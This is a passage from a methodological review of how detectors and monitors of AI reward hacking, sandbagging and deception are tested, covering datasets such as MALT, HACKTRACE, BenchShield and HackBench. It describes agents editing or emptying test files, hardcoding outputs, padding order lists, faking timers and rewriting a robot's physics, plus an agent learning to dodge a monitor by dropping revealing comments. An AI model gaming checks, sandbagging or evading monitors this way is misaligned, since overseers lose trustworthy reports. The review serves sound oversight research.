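| Held-out dataset | Model that wrote the responses | Cases | AUROC before fine-tuning | AUROC after | Change |
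|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | GPT-4o | 2,046 | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |
| Jozdien | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,605 | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
| TRACE | Claude Opus 4.5 | 517 | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
| MALT | Various | 419 | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
| Countdown-Code | o4-mini | 334 | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
| Matonski prompts | GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
| Average of the six | | | 0.859 | 0.895 | +0.036 |

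The average gain comes entirely from Jozdien. Across the other five datasets, the average change is a loss of about 0.005.

Readers need the column of scores before fine-tuning to interpret the rest. The fine-tuned model's AUROC of 0.742 on TRACE may be low because the dataset is hard, rather than because the model failed to generalise. The same model scored only 0.716 there before fine-tuning. The four strongest of the large models that Quan and colleagues tested without fine-tuning were also 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on TRACE and MALT than on the other four datasets.

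On School of Reward Hacks, by contrast, fine-tuning on the other datasets made the detector worse. Quan and colleagues don't identify the cause, but the detector may have learned to judge by the prompt. More than half of the cases in the other datasets come from Jozdien, where hacks and clean answers are not paired by prompt. Learning which prompts tend to go with hacks would not help on School of Reward Hacks, where almost every prompt has one answer of each kind. Fine-tuning a detector on the prompts alone would show whether the training data contains such a cue.

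The training method matters too. When Quan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same model to reason before stating a probability, its AUROC on School of Reward Hacks rose from 0.862 to 0.879. The gain came from a single run and was not statistically significant, but the large fall did not recur.

A good ranking on a new source doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. On the Matonski prompts, fine-tuning slightly improved the ranking, as measured by AUROC, but accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 fell from 93% to 83%.

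Changing the format had a larger effect than changing the dataset. *RH-Detect* also has a multiple-choice track, in which the detector judges whether a selected answer is the hacking one. A detector fine-tuned on multiple-choice cases scored 0.999 on other multiple-choice cases but 0.492, about chance, on open-ended ones. A detector fine-tuned on open-ended cases scored 0.445 on multiple-choice cases, below the untrained model's 0.587. But only the multiple-choice track includes sycophancy (agreeing with the user to win approval), so these scores don't show how much of the failure is due to the change in format and how much to the change in behaviour.

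### Why 0.997 and 0.895 are not comparable

Quan and colleagues also trained the detector on all six datasets and tested it on 514 other cases from the same datasets, where its AUROC was 0.997. That figure comes from a single ranking of all 514 cases, while the held-out figure of 0.895 is an average of six separate rankings, so the difference of about 0.10 is not a reliable measure of the inflation from testing on familiar sources.

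In a pooled ranking of the 5,021 cases, about 71% of the possible pairs of a hack and a clean case combine cases from different datasets. Suppose a detector gives every hack in dataset A a score of 0.6 and every clean case 0.4, while in dataset B the hacks score 0.3 and the clean cases 0.1. Within each dataset, it ranks every hack above every clean case. But if the datasets are the same size and half of each is hacks, its pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because B's hacks rank below A's clean cases. If the detector learned to recognise dataset B and add 0.3 to the score of every case in it, its pooled AUROC would rise to 1.0, although it would be no better at telling hacks from clean cases in either dataset.

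Before fine-tuning, the model's pooled AUROC on the 514 cases was 0.783, well below its average of 0.859 over the separate datasets. Part of the rise to 0.997 after fine-tuning could therefore come from putting the six datasets on a common scale.

The published figures allow a fairer comparison for the larger datasets. A pooled AUROC of 0.997 means the detector misranked 0.3% of the pairs. If the 514 cases have the same mix as the whole collection, about 16% of the pairs lie within School of Reward Hacks. Even if every misranked pair were among these, the AUROC on that dataset would be 1 − 0.003/0.16, or about 0.98. It was 0.729 when School of Reward Hacks was left out of training, so the gap on the same dataset is at least 0.25.

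The same calculation for Jozdien gives a score of at least 0.97 with the dataset in training, compared with 0.984 without it, so leaving it out lowered the score little or not at all. For TRACE, which supplies only about 1% of the pairs, the minimum is 0.70. The pooled score could still have been 0.997 even if training on TRACE had not improved the detector's poor results on it.

Only part of the 0.25 gap is leakage. A detector trained on School of Reward Hacks learns the dataset's templates and labelling method, but it also learns about the kinds of hack the dataset contains, and some of what it learns about those hacks would be useful elsewhere.

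### New problems, same exploits

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) held out programming problems instead of datasets. They had one model, Qwen3-8B, make 173,561 attempts at competition problems. The model could edit the test file in one version of the environment but not in the other. The instructions in both versions told it to make the tests pass by any means necessary. The researchers trained detectors on attempts at 375 problems and tested them on attempts at 315 others.

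Their main measure avoids the pooling problem by computing the AUROC separately for each test problem that has both hacks and honest attempts, then averaging over those 239 problems. The two methods can give very different scores. When they asked Qwen3-8B whether each submission took a shortcut, its AUROC on problems with editable tests was 0.790 pooled but 0.672 within problems. The best of their detectors that need no extra run of the language model scored 0.997 within problems, using Qwen's internal activations and 22 hand-written features of the final files.

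This design prevents a detector from scoring well by recognising problems that are easy to hack. It also avoids the main artefact in *Terminal Wrench*, because the hacks and the honest attempts at a problem come from the same model with the same instructions. But the same process labelled both sides of the split, so several kinds of leakage remain possible.

Another model, GPT-5.4, assigned most of the labels. Its evidence included the output of code that compares the original and final test files and reports, for example, whether the agent weakened any test cases. Fifteen of the 22 hand-written features come from the same code. If the code misreads an edit, the feature and the label can be wrong in the same way. A human annotator who could not see the labels agreed with 97% of them in a sample of 305, so these shared errors probably inflate the score only slightly.

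Jiang and colleagues also found and removed a feature that leaked the labels. At first, they sent GPT-5.4 only attempts that met a minimum length and either passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and they counted all others as clean. One candidate feature, "evidence present", was set only for attempts that GPT-5.4 had judged. In the read-only environment, no test can change, so the detector's other 15 features never vary. The detector's AUROC there was 0.883 with "evidence present" and exactly 0.500 without it.

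This is one of the few direct measurements of a leak through a hand-engineered feature. The feature carried no information about the agent's actions beyond what the screening rule had used, and it would not exist outside the study. Holding out problems did not prevent the leak, because the training and test problems had gone through the same screening.

The screening had also mislabelled one type of hack, in which the attempt emptied the test file and offered no solution. Most of these attempts fell below the minimum length, so they were not judged and were labelled clean, and detectors trained on those labels learned to treat them as clean. When Jiang and colleagues later had GPT-5.4 judge these attempts, two of the detectors ranked them as less likely to be hacks than honest failures, with AUROCs of 0.16 and 0.20. As long as the training and test labels shared the error, these misses counted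 as correct verdicts.

Jiang and colleagues also changed the read-only instructions by removing the wording that allowed shortcuts, and the share of attempts with a shortcut fell from 22% to 0.9%. Without retraining, their activation-based detectors caught 70% to 86% of the 37 remaining hacks and flagged at most 0.3% of the honest attempts. This is encouraging, although the 37 hacks come from only ten problems.

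### Leaving out an exploit family

The two environments in *HACKTRACE* also let researchers hold out an exploit family, at least approximately. Where the model can edit the tests, about 98% of the hacks in the test problems edit them. Where it cannot, the hacks hardcode the expected outputs or treat the visible inputs as special cases. Jiang and colleagues trained five small classifiers on activations from the editable environment alone and tested them on new problems in both environments. The classifiers differ only in how they combine information from the tokens of a response.

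| How the classifier combines tokens | Mostly test tampering, as in training | Hardcoding and special cases, unseen | Hardcoding and special cases, after adding examples to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight highest scores | 0.980 | 0.959 | 0.997 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.963 | 0.785 | 0.997 |
| Highest average over 32 tokens in a row | 0.974 | 0.770 | 0.997 |
| Weighted average with learned weights | 0.990 | 0.671 | 0.997 |
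| Last token only | 0.962 | 0.592 | 0.995 |

The five classifiers perform almost equally well on the familiar family, so a developer would have little reason to prefer one. On the unfamiliar family, they range from nearly perfect to not much better than chance. The classifier with the best score on test tampering has the second worst on hardcoding. The instructions also differ between the environments, so some of the drop in performance may be due to the different prompts.

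Hand-written features show the same dependence more clearly. The 15 features that describe edits to the test file score 0.988 where the agent can edit tests and 0.500 where it can't. The other seven describe the solution, for instance whether it contains the expected outputs word for word, and score 0.614 where the agent can edit tests and 0.978 where it can't. All 22 together score at least 0.973 in both environments. That result is fair for these two exploit families, but it was possible because the people who wrote the features already knew about both. The test doesn't show how the 22 features would do on a third family.

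Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested a task family that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. An agent has to match customer orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work. Two rules for detecting these tricks caught all 14 attempts in 60 runs by a small Llama model, with one false alarm among 35 honest failures. The same rules define an attempt in the labels, so Kezendirane uses their score as a reference point rather than ranking it against the other detectors.

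In the held-out exploit, the agent pads the list of required orders. An agent that has finished two of four required orders scores 50%, but if it adds two irrelevant orders and completes them, it scores four out of six, or 67%. Neither rule covers this. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught all ten scripted examples of the known tricks but none of five padded runs, and then none of 25 new padded runs. In most of its explanations for the first five, it described the extra orders accurately but concluded that the agent had simply not finished. It did so even when the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress.

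A weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, scored much better. With the full record of actions, it flagged all 25 of the new padded runs and none of 25 honest ones designed to look similar. But its explanations described things that had not happened. In the first set of padded runs, for example, they said that the agent had removed required orders or had completed the extra ones without doing the work. When Kezendirane gave the judge additional structured evidence, it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs. A perfect score on an unseen exploit can therefore come from a mistake that happens to give the right answer, and reading the explanations is an easy way to check.

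Kezendirane's study has one held-out exploit, and the same person designed the exploit, the rules and the prompts. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, has a split of exploit types that would suit a larger test. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, fine-tuned language models on 371 examples of 13 types, and measured how often the models used the other 13. The experiment tests whether models learn to hack, so its results are not evidence about detectors.

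To adapt the design, one team could write features from the first 13 types, and another could score the finished detector on hacks of the remaining 13 and on honest solutions to the same problems. The labels would need checking, because EleutherAI found that some apparent hacks were honest but buggy programs that had passed because the tests were too weak. Types that work in nearly the same way would also need to be grouped before the split so that they stay in the same half.

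### Counting families instead of hacks

If a detector catches 40 of 50 hacks from families that its author had not seen, its catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The interval assumes 50 independent results, but a detector tends to catch or miss hacks from the same family together. For example, a detector that recognises one overwritten checking function will probably recognise others.

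The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike results are within a family than between families. At 0 they are no more alike, and at 1 the detector catches either all of a family or none of it. With m hacks in each family, n hacks carry as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If the 50 hacks come from five families of ten and ρ is 0.5, this is 50 / 5.5, or about nine. The confidence interval then runs from about 48% to 95%, so the test can't distinguish a detector that misses half of all new hacks from one that misses very few.

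Collecting more hacks from the same five families barely helps. With 100 from each, the 500 hacks are equivalent to 9.9 independent ones, and collecting more cannot raise that number above 5 / 0.5, or ten. If the original 50 hacks were spread over 25 families, with two from each, they would be equivalent to about 33 independent ones. By the same formula, ten hacks from each of EleutherAI's 13 held-out types would be equivalent to about 24.

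Kezendirane's 25 padded runs are good evidence about padding but very little evidence about unfamiliar exploits in general. The average in *RH-Detect* has a similar weakness because it covers only six datasets, and having many cases in each doesn't make up for that. If the six were a random sample of all the datasets someone might test on, the 95% confidence interval for the average change of +0.036 would run from about −0.09 to +0.16. We therefore can't tell from the published data whether fine-tuning helps or harms on a new source.

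### Detectors that developers can update

Developers can retrain a detector on examples of a new exploit, so some will consider these tests too harsh. The last column of the *HACKTRACE* table supports this objection. All five classifiers scored at least 0.995 on hardcoding once the training data included it, and none lost more than 0.016 on test tampering. However, the added data contained about 15,000 hacks, so the result doesn't show how well retraining would work with only the first dozen examples.

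Someone also has to notice a new exploit before the detector can be updated. If reviewers read only the runs that the detector flags, they will never see an exploit that it always misses, as Gemini missed padding. Jiang and colleagues found how widespread the emptied test files were by having GPT-5.4 judge a random sample of 1,000 attempts that the screening had skipped, of which 104 were hacks. A team that relies on the detector to find new exploits needs its score from before an update, while one that regularly reviews random unflagged runs can reasonably care most about the score afterward.

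If the agent's training penalises whatever the detector flags, the agent may learn to evade each updated detector. Jiang and colleagues used a word-based classifier this way, and its AUROC on the model's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 after 240 training steps. The model was still using shortcuts but had mostly stopped writing the comments that revealed them. This is not inevitable, since a penalty based on the 22 hand-written features held up over the same period. But holding out an exploit family would not have predicted the word-based classifier's failure, because the model kept using the same family and changed only how the exploits looked.

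Held-out tests can also be too harsh because datasets define hacking differently. *Countdown-Code* counts hacks only among solutions that pass the visible tests, while Jiang and colleagues also count attempts that fail. In their experiments on problems with editable tests, detectors trained to recognise only successful hacks had AUROCs of 0.13 to 0.65 for attempts in general. Training on all attempts raised this to between 0.95 and 0.998. A detector could therefore fall below chance on a new dataset with no unfamiliar exploits, just because that dataset and its training data treat failed attempts differently.

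### What public datasets have in common

Holding out a source may also be too lenient. Deshpande and colleagues built the catalogue behind TRACE by adding detail to the six categories of Shihab and colleagues. They also took ideas for stylistic hacks from School of Reward Hacks and included behaviours observed in EvilGenie. Someone who wrote features from Shihab and colleagues' categories and tested them on TRACE could truthfully report a source-held-out test, even though the hacks in TRACE come from a more detailed version of the same list.

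The datasets also have similar origins. In five of the six that Quan and colleagues used, the responses come from OpenAI or Anthropic models, so habits of wording may carry over from one dataset to another. In four of the six, the responses come from models that were prompted to hack, so a detector may learn to recognise the style of a model following instructions.

Leaving a source out of training doesn't necessarily leave out its exploits either. Quan and colleagues classify some hacks in Jozdien, TRACE and MALT alike as hardcoding. Countdown-Code appears to be the exception, since it supplies every case in their reward tampering category. Leaving it out removed the whole category from training, and the detector still scored 0.999. But Countdown-Code's hacks overwrite a checking function, which is much like the test modification found in TRACE, though Quan and colleagues put the two in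 different categories.

Both objections can be right. A new labelling rule can make a test harder than ordinary use, while exploits and models shared with the training sources make it easier. Either effect could be larger, so a source-held-out score is neither a lower nor an upper bound on performance in use.

Grouping related datasets before splitting them would make the test less lenient. School of Reward Hacks, Jozdien and TRACE overlap in their exploits, and one of them borrowed from another, so a tester could leave out all three at once. Only 853 of the 5,021 cases would remain for training, which might lower the score for reasons unrelated to leakage. Training on 853 cases drawn from all six datasets would be a fair comparison, and neither run needs new data.

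## Tests on naturally occurring hacks and independently checked labels

Many of the hacks in the held-out tests came from models instructed to hack, and many of the labels came from a rule or a language model that read the same trajectory as the detector. Natural hacks contain no traces of such an instruction, and labels based on other evidence, such as system records, are less likely to repeat the detector's mistakes. But natural hacks are rare, so researchers have to search for them, and the search can favour some detectors over others.

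### How METR found its natural hacks

METR released MALT in October 2025 to check the language-model monitors it uses in its own evaluations. The dataset contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. To find hacks, METR checked existing runs for anomalous scores, searched for keywords such as "cheating", "exploit", "hack" and "patch", and had a model classify some transcripts. A person reviewed every suspected hack before it entered the dataset. In one hack, an agent told to make a fine-tuning script run faster skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model.

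The published total of 103 reward hacking examples is a count of labels. Five runs have two labels each, so the dataset contains 98 hacked runs. Reviewers read 1,014 other runs and confirmed that they were benign. Another 8,229 runs are only presumed benign, and METR expects about 6% of those labels, or about 490, to be wrong. That is nearly three times the 171 natural runs in which reviewers confirmed any of the behaviours on their list. If a tester treated all 8,229 as clean, even a perfect detector could appear to have a 6% false positive rate. METR avoids this by testing its monitors only on reviewed runs.

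Each monitor reads a transcript in chunks, with the first five messages included each time, and gives a score from 0 to 10. The best monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). At a 5% false positive rate, which produces about as many false alarms as METR's staff have time to review, these monitors caught 87% of the hacks and 78% of the sandbagging. Quan and colleagues' judges, by contrast, did worse on MALT and TRACE than on the other datasets in that study.

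METR used one prompt for all its monitors and did not refine it by trial and error, which rules out the most obvious way of fitting a prompt to the test cases. However, the prompt lists specific ways of cheating, including exploiting the order in which the scoring function computes its results. An example this specific may well come from a run that somebody had already seen. If that run is in the test set, the prompt gives the monitors a small amount of information about the test set.

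### Search words that favour similar detectors

Suppose 40 of 100 natural hacks contain one of the words an investigator searches for. The search finds all 40, and a check for odd scores finds 15 of the other 60, so the collection has 55 hacks. A detector that flags the same words catches 40 of those 55, for a measured recall of 73%, although its true recall is 40%.

This can happen even if the investigator and the detector's author have never met, because "hack" and "exploit" are obvious words to look for. Human review doesn't correct it, because reviewers can remove honest runs that the search picked up by mistake but can't add the 45 hacks that nobody found.

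The other two methods have similar effects. Searching for anomalous scores misses hacks that produce a believable score, so it favours detectors that use the size of the score. Selecting transcripts with a language model favours LLM judges. In MALT, the monitors' prompt and the search list share several terms, including "cheating" and "exploit". This overlap probably matters less for a language model than for a text pattern, because the model can recognise a hack without those words.

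METR doesn't report how many hacks each method found. If it did, a tester could score a keyword detector only on hacks found through odd scores, and an LLM judge only on hacks found without the help of a language model. There is some informal evidence of this kind, since the monitors missed a few obvious hacks that METR discovered by other means. In one run, an agent that had to speed up a program altered the clock so that the scoring script would measure a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 on the grounds that the agent had not mocked any timers.

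### Why MALT cannot compare natural and prompted cases

The difference between the AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91 could reflect the type of behaviour as well as whether it was prompted. All 98 hacks are natural, and nearly all the sandbagging runs are prompted. In the 1,505 prompted runs, the model sabotaged the task, refused it on a pretext, imitated a weaker model or otherwise held back. METR also tried prompting models to hack, but this did not work very well.

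Hiding the agent's reasoning had little effect on the detection of reward hacking but made sandbagging noticeably harder to detect. METR suspects this is because a hack leaves traces in the code, while an agent that sandbags may leave none outside its reasoning. The lower AUROC for sandbagging could therefore come from the behaviour rather than the prompting.

METR avoided one of the artefacts in *Terminal Wrench*. It had Claude Sonnet 4 delete any mention of the instruction from the agents' reasoning, and ran the same edit on every reasoning trace, including those from unprompted runs. Signs of editing are therefore much less likely to reveal the label.

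Natural data can still contain artefacts, because the hacks and the clean runs may come from different models. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 988 of the 1,014 reviewed clean runs but only 27 of the 98 hacks. OpenAI's o3 produced 44 of the hacks and one of the reviewed clean runs, and its reasoning isn't visible in the data. The table gives the AUROC of two hypothetical detectors that use no information about hacking.

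| What the detector flags | Hacks flagged | Reviewed clean runs flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any run by a model other than Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 | 71 of 98 | 26 of 1,014 | 0.85 |
| Any run without visible reasoning | 53 of 98 | 2 of 1,014 | 0.77 |

These shortcuts probably don't explain the 0.96, because an LLM judge that has never seen MALT has no particular reason to flag a run for coming from o3. RewardHackWatch's classifier was trained on the dataset, so it could have learned them. Comparing hacks and clean runs by the same model would test for this, but MALT is poorly suited to that comparison. In 24 of the 27 hacks by the two Claude models, the agent ignored an instruction without also bypassing a constraint, so a detector might score low only because such cases are hard to recognise.

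The sandbagging test has a more extreme version of this problem, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all 1,505 prompted runs and none of the reviewed clean ones. METR told the monitor which model had produced each transcript and saw no difference in performance, which is some evidence that the monitor doesn't use the model's identity.

### Hacks that nobody reviewed

*EvilGenie* also contains natural hacks, and Gabor and colleagues looked for them with three automatic measures: the rule for edited test files, an LLM judge, and held-out tests. They created the held-out tests by removing 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, before the agent started. A solution that passes all the visible tests but fails a held-out one may have hardcoded the answers to the visible tests.

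This measure produces both false positives and false negatives. Of the 14 solutions it flagged, seven were hacks, three were heuristics and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. It failed to flag three heuristic solutions by Claude Code that passed every test, because the held-out cases came from the same weak test suite as the visible ones. It also doesn't apply when an agent hardcodes a few answers but still fails the visible tests.

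The LLM judges seemed to do better. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes on problems with sound tests. But only about four of the 12 hacks occurred on such problems, judging by the rates Gabor and colleagues report for each agent. A judge that misses half of all hacks would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The other hacks were on problems whose tests reject some valid answers, where even the human reviewers found it debatable what counted as a hack.

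The human review may also have inflated the judges' recall. Suppose a set of runs contains 20 hacks. The automatic measures together flag 12 of them, reviewers confirm those 12, and nobody reads the other runs. The combined measures then have a measured recall of 100% (12/12) but a true recall of 60% (12/20). A single judge that caught nine of the 12 would have a measured recall of 75% and a true recall of 45%. Precision is unaffected because reviewers read everything the measures flagged.

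Using several detectors to choose cases for review reduces this bias only if they miss different hacks. Gabor and colleagues used five LLM judges, but every judge read only the problem and the final solution file. All five judges and both of the other measures would have missed a hack that left no trace in that file, passed the held-out tests and did not touch the two test files. Gabor and colleagues consider it unlikely that they missed many hacks, which is plausible for short programming problems. They spot-checked some of the unflagged solutions, and interfering with the test runner without editing those test files takes more effort than hardcoding an answer.

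However, a small spot check can find no hacks even when the detectors missed many. Suppose a team reads a random 50 of its 300 unflagged runs and finds no hacks. If the 300 runs contained 15 hacks, this would still happen about 6% of the time. If the detectors had caught 12 other hacks, their recall would be 12/27, or 44%. If the team instead finds one hack in the 50, it can estimate that there are six in the 300, which gives a recall of 12/18, or 67%. This estimate is rough, but it includes hacks that the detectors missed.

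Gabor and colleagues compare their results with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs. The monitor missed 16.7% of the known hacks in both studies: two of 12 in Gabor and colleagues' study (95% confidence interval about 5% to 45%) and three of 18 in METR's (about 6% to 39%). Because these intervals are so wide, the exact match is a coincidence and is weak evidence of how often LLM judges miss hacks.

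### Labels based on more than the trajectory

Reading a trajectory doesn't always reveal whether the agent cheated. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent downloaded a public repository file that contained the hidden answers, converted it into the required format and received full marks. Another agent solved the task properly and received the same reward. A reviewer has to know what was in the file to tell the two runs apart.

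Zheng and colleagues labeled trajectories using the transcript, the grader's source code, the outcome record and the task's configuration. The transcript shows what the agent attempted, the grader's code shows whether the attempt could have affected the score, and the outcome record shows whether it did. Three annotators independently reviewed each of 456 trajectories, and the team then resolved their disagreements. The collection includes natural and elicited hacks.

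They then tested how well a language model could reproduce these labels from only the task description, the trajectory and the final outcome. Its accuracy averaged 36.4% over three trials. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the clean runs. The paper doesn't make clear whether the sample had 40 trajectories in total or 40 of each kind. No division of 40 trajectories gives both error rates, but with 40 of each kind they correspond to 26 missed hacks and 25 false alarms. For comparison, the monitor that caught 87% of MALT's hacks at a 5% FPR would be 91% accurate at those rates on an evenly split sample like this one.

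Zheng and colleagues conclude that a trajectory alone doesn't carry enough signal for reliable detection, but their result doesn't quite support this. A model with no useful information would be right about half the time. This one did worse, and reversing all its verdicts would have raised its accuracy to about 64%. Something other than missing evidence must explain why it did worse than guessing.

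The choice of cases may explain this. The main experiment in *BenchShield* covers 60 tasks, chosen because an automatic inspection of the task files could not attribute the exploit to the agent. If the sample came from these tasks, it contained few easy cases. The clean runs may also have looked suspicious. In part of that experiment, honest agents received guidance taken from the reference solution to keep them on the intended route, so a reader of their transcripts could reasonably suspect that they had found the answers somewhere. The paper doesn't specify whether the sample included these runs.

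MALT's cases went through the opposite kind of selection. METR found the hacks using keywords, odd scores and a model that read transcripts, and reviewers then confirmed them. These hacks therefore tend to be recognisable from the transcript, so a monitor that reads the same transcript has a good chance of detecting them.

Some of the misses could have come from a difference in definitions. Zheng and colleagues count an attempted hack even if it had no effect on the reward, and some of the attempts in their collection tried to exploit a weakness that the grader did not have. The model had no fixed definition of reward hacking to apply and had access to the final outcome, so it may have classified failed attempts as honest work. The difference in definitions would not explain the false alarms.

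Because the sample is small, chance could also account for part of the gap. It could explain why accuracy is below 50%, but not why it is so far below the 91% on MALT. With 29 correct verdicts out of 80, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about 27% to 47% if the results are independent. But the 80 trajectories come from only 26 tasks. In the worst case, they are equivalent to 26 independent results, and the interval widens to about 21% to 55%.

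*BenchShield*'s own detector, which uses records from the system that runs the agents, has a reported accuracy of 96%. Comparing this with the transcript-only model's 36.4% overstates the value of the records. The 96% covers only the 126 of 144 runs on which the detector gave a verdict, and accuracy drops to 84% if the 18 abstentions count as failures. The annotators also classified the hacks using the same seven integrity categories that the detector checks, which makes agreement easier. Even so, the detector flagged 50 of 60 hacks and only three of 84 honest runs, so it clearly had better evidence or better instructions than the transcript-only model. Testing the same model on the same runs with each set of evidence separately would show how much of the difference comes from the records.

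System records can also miss hacks that are visible in the trajectory. One task required a program that makes a simulated robot walk, jump and run. The agent submitted a program that, when the grader ran it, rewrote the robot's physical model so that its parts weighed almost nothing. The system log showed only that the agent had written the required file. The evidence was in the code, where a comment described the altered robot as "checker-friendly". *BenchShield* caught the hack because a language model read the submitted file. From system records alone, the verdict would have been "inconclusive", which an honest agent also receives on a malformed task.

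### Natural and injected hacks in HackBench

A benchmark that contains both natural and artificial hacks could show directly whether natural ones are harder to detect. HackBench, from *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), contains 41 trajectories with natural hacks and 128 with injected ones. The trajectories are long records of agents doing machine-learning research. The monitor has to list the commands that carried out the hack, and the median trajectory has one such command among 264.

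GLM-5.2, a language model, made each injected case by inserting hacking commands into a real trajectory and changing the later outputs that those commands would have affected. Two other models checked the result, and people settled the cases where the two models disagreed. Li and colleagues used this method because their agents rarely hacked when the instructions prohibited it, and the natural hacks they found were of only a few types.

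The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 of 64.9 out of 100 over all 169 trajectories. Natural hacks make up only a quarter of the benchmark, so this average is compatible with very different scores on them. An average of 70 on the injected hacks would imply about 49 on the natural ones, while an average of 60 would imply about 80. The overall scores therefore don't show whether injected hacks are a good substitute for natural ones.

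Separate averages for injected and natural hacks would help, but they still wouldn't separate the effect of a hack's origin from the effect of its type. The injected hacks cover eight categories, while the natural ones were mostly of a few kinds, such as fabricated results and favourable random seeds. A fair comparison would use one type of hack, such as fabricated results, and match the trajectories by length and by the model that produced them.

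The way the natural hacks were found also favours one of the monitors, GPT-5.6 Sol. It screened the trajectories for candidates, which human auditors then checked. Any natural hack that GPT-5.6 Sol missed is therefore absent from the benchmark, as in the example with 20 hacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the second-highest recall of the eight monitors, at 68.6%, but the screening may not be the reason, since three-quarters of the cases were injected.

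Injected hacks could be easier to find than natural ones because the agent's surrounding reasoning doesn't lead up to them, or harder because the model that inserted them tried to hide them. GLM-5.2 wrote the injected hacks but had the lowest score of all the monitors, so writing them evidently didn't help it much. HackBench also has no clean trajectories, so it measures how well a monitor finds the hacking commands in a run that contains some, but not how often it would flag a run that contains none.

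### Detectors of deception

Natural cases of deception are even harder to collect. When METR searched its existing runs for sandbagging, it found agents that gave up early but no severe examples. A person who reads a transcript can often see that an agent overwrote a test, but labeling a statement as a lie also requires knowing what the model believed.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) narrows the problem to detecting statements that a model believes to be false. It accepts three kinds of evidence for a belief: clear evidence of the fact in the conversation, such as the output of a tool; a different answer from the model once the pressure to lie is gone; or training that required the model to learn the fact. In the last two cases, the transcript alone doesn't determine the label, so a detector that reads only the transcript can't reproduce the labelling rule.

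One test uses two models that researchers had trained differently. Both deny having a particular hidden goal, but the denial is true for only one of them. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same structure. A probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

The probe was trained on other falsehoods, mostly ones that the conversation itself exposes, so it could not have learned to identify the lying model by some difference between the two models unrelated to lying. In another test, probes distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997, which a difference between models can't explain. This is stronger evidence than a high score on labels assigned by reading the text, though it still concerns goals that researchers deliberately trained into the models.

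Probes can score almost perfectly on one dataset and fail on another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested probes on ten deception datasets. When they trained a probe on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the rest, its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A standard probe, trained on simple facts that the model stated under instructions to be honest or deceptive, averaged 0.689 across the same datasets. The probes trained on each dataset may have learned more about the relevant kind of deception, how the dataset's makers produced their lies, or both, and we can't tell which from the scores.

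The standard probe did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.374, on a dataset that tests whether models lie under pressure about facts they know. The transcript-only model in *BenchShield* also did worse than guessing. In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model played a Boeing spokesperson whose role gave it a reason to lie. It told the truth, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may react when a model departs from what its role demands.

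They also trained probes for 16 particular types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. When they picked the probe that scored best on each dataset, the average AUROC rose to 0.797. They call this an oracle result because the choice requires labelled cases. A single probe chosen on a small validation sample averaged 0.721. Some of the additional gain is real, since the best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. But both halves come from the same source, so a probe that relied on an artefact would do well on both.

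Hollinsworth and colleagues responded to such failures by training larger probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source. They describe the collection as largely artificial because models rarely deceive without encouragement. In tests on tool-using agents, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the best monitors that read only the agents' actions. Only the dishonest agents in these tests had instructions to carry out a hidden side task.

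The design guards against part of the problem found in *Terminal Wrench*. The clean cases include the steps that instructed agents took before they started on the side task, so a probe can't get a perfect score just by detecting the instruction. But the probe uses the activations of a model that still has the instruction in its context, while the text monitors aren't given the agent's system prompt, which presumably contains the instruction. This difference in access may explain the probe's small lead. A model that sabotaged a task without being told to would have no such instruction for a probe to detect.

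The probes also depend on a question that the researchers added after each of the agent's actions. In one test, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. In the other, they asked whether it had taken actions "towards a hidden side task", because less specific questions produced false alarms in the long episodes. That second question describes exactly what the dishonest agents had been told to do. It works like a hand-written feature, and the researchers wrote it knowing what form every case of sabotage in the test would take.

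## Blinding, frozen detectors and independent test authors

Hollinsworth and colleagues knew about the sabotage in their test. That knowledge wasn't in the detector's training set, so splitting the data differently wouldn't have removed it. The remedy is to control what people know when they write features, test cases and labels. Diagnostic medicine has rules for this, and medical researchers have measured the effects of breaking them.

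### What medicine requires and what it has measured

A study of a medical test compares the test with a reference standard, the best available way of finding out who has the disease. The person reading the test should not know the diagnosis, and the person making the diagnosis should not know the test result. The test result also must not count towards the diagnosis, because that would partly compare the test with itself. The patients should come from one group in which the diagnosis is in doubt, rather than from a group of sick people and a group of healthy volunteers.

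For detectors of reward hacking, the equivalent safeguards are to write features without having read the test cases, label runs without seeing the detector's output, keep the detector's features out of the labelling rule, and draw the hacks and the clean runs from the same process.

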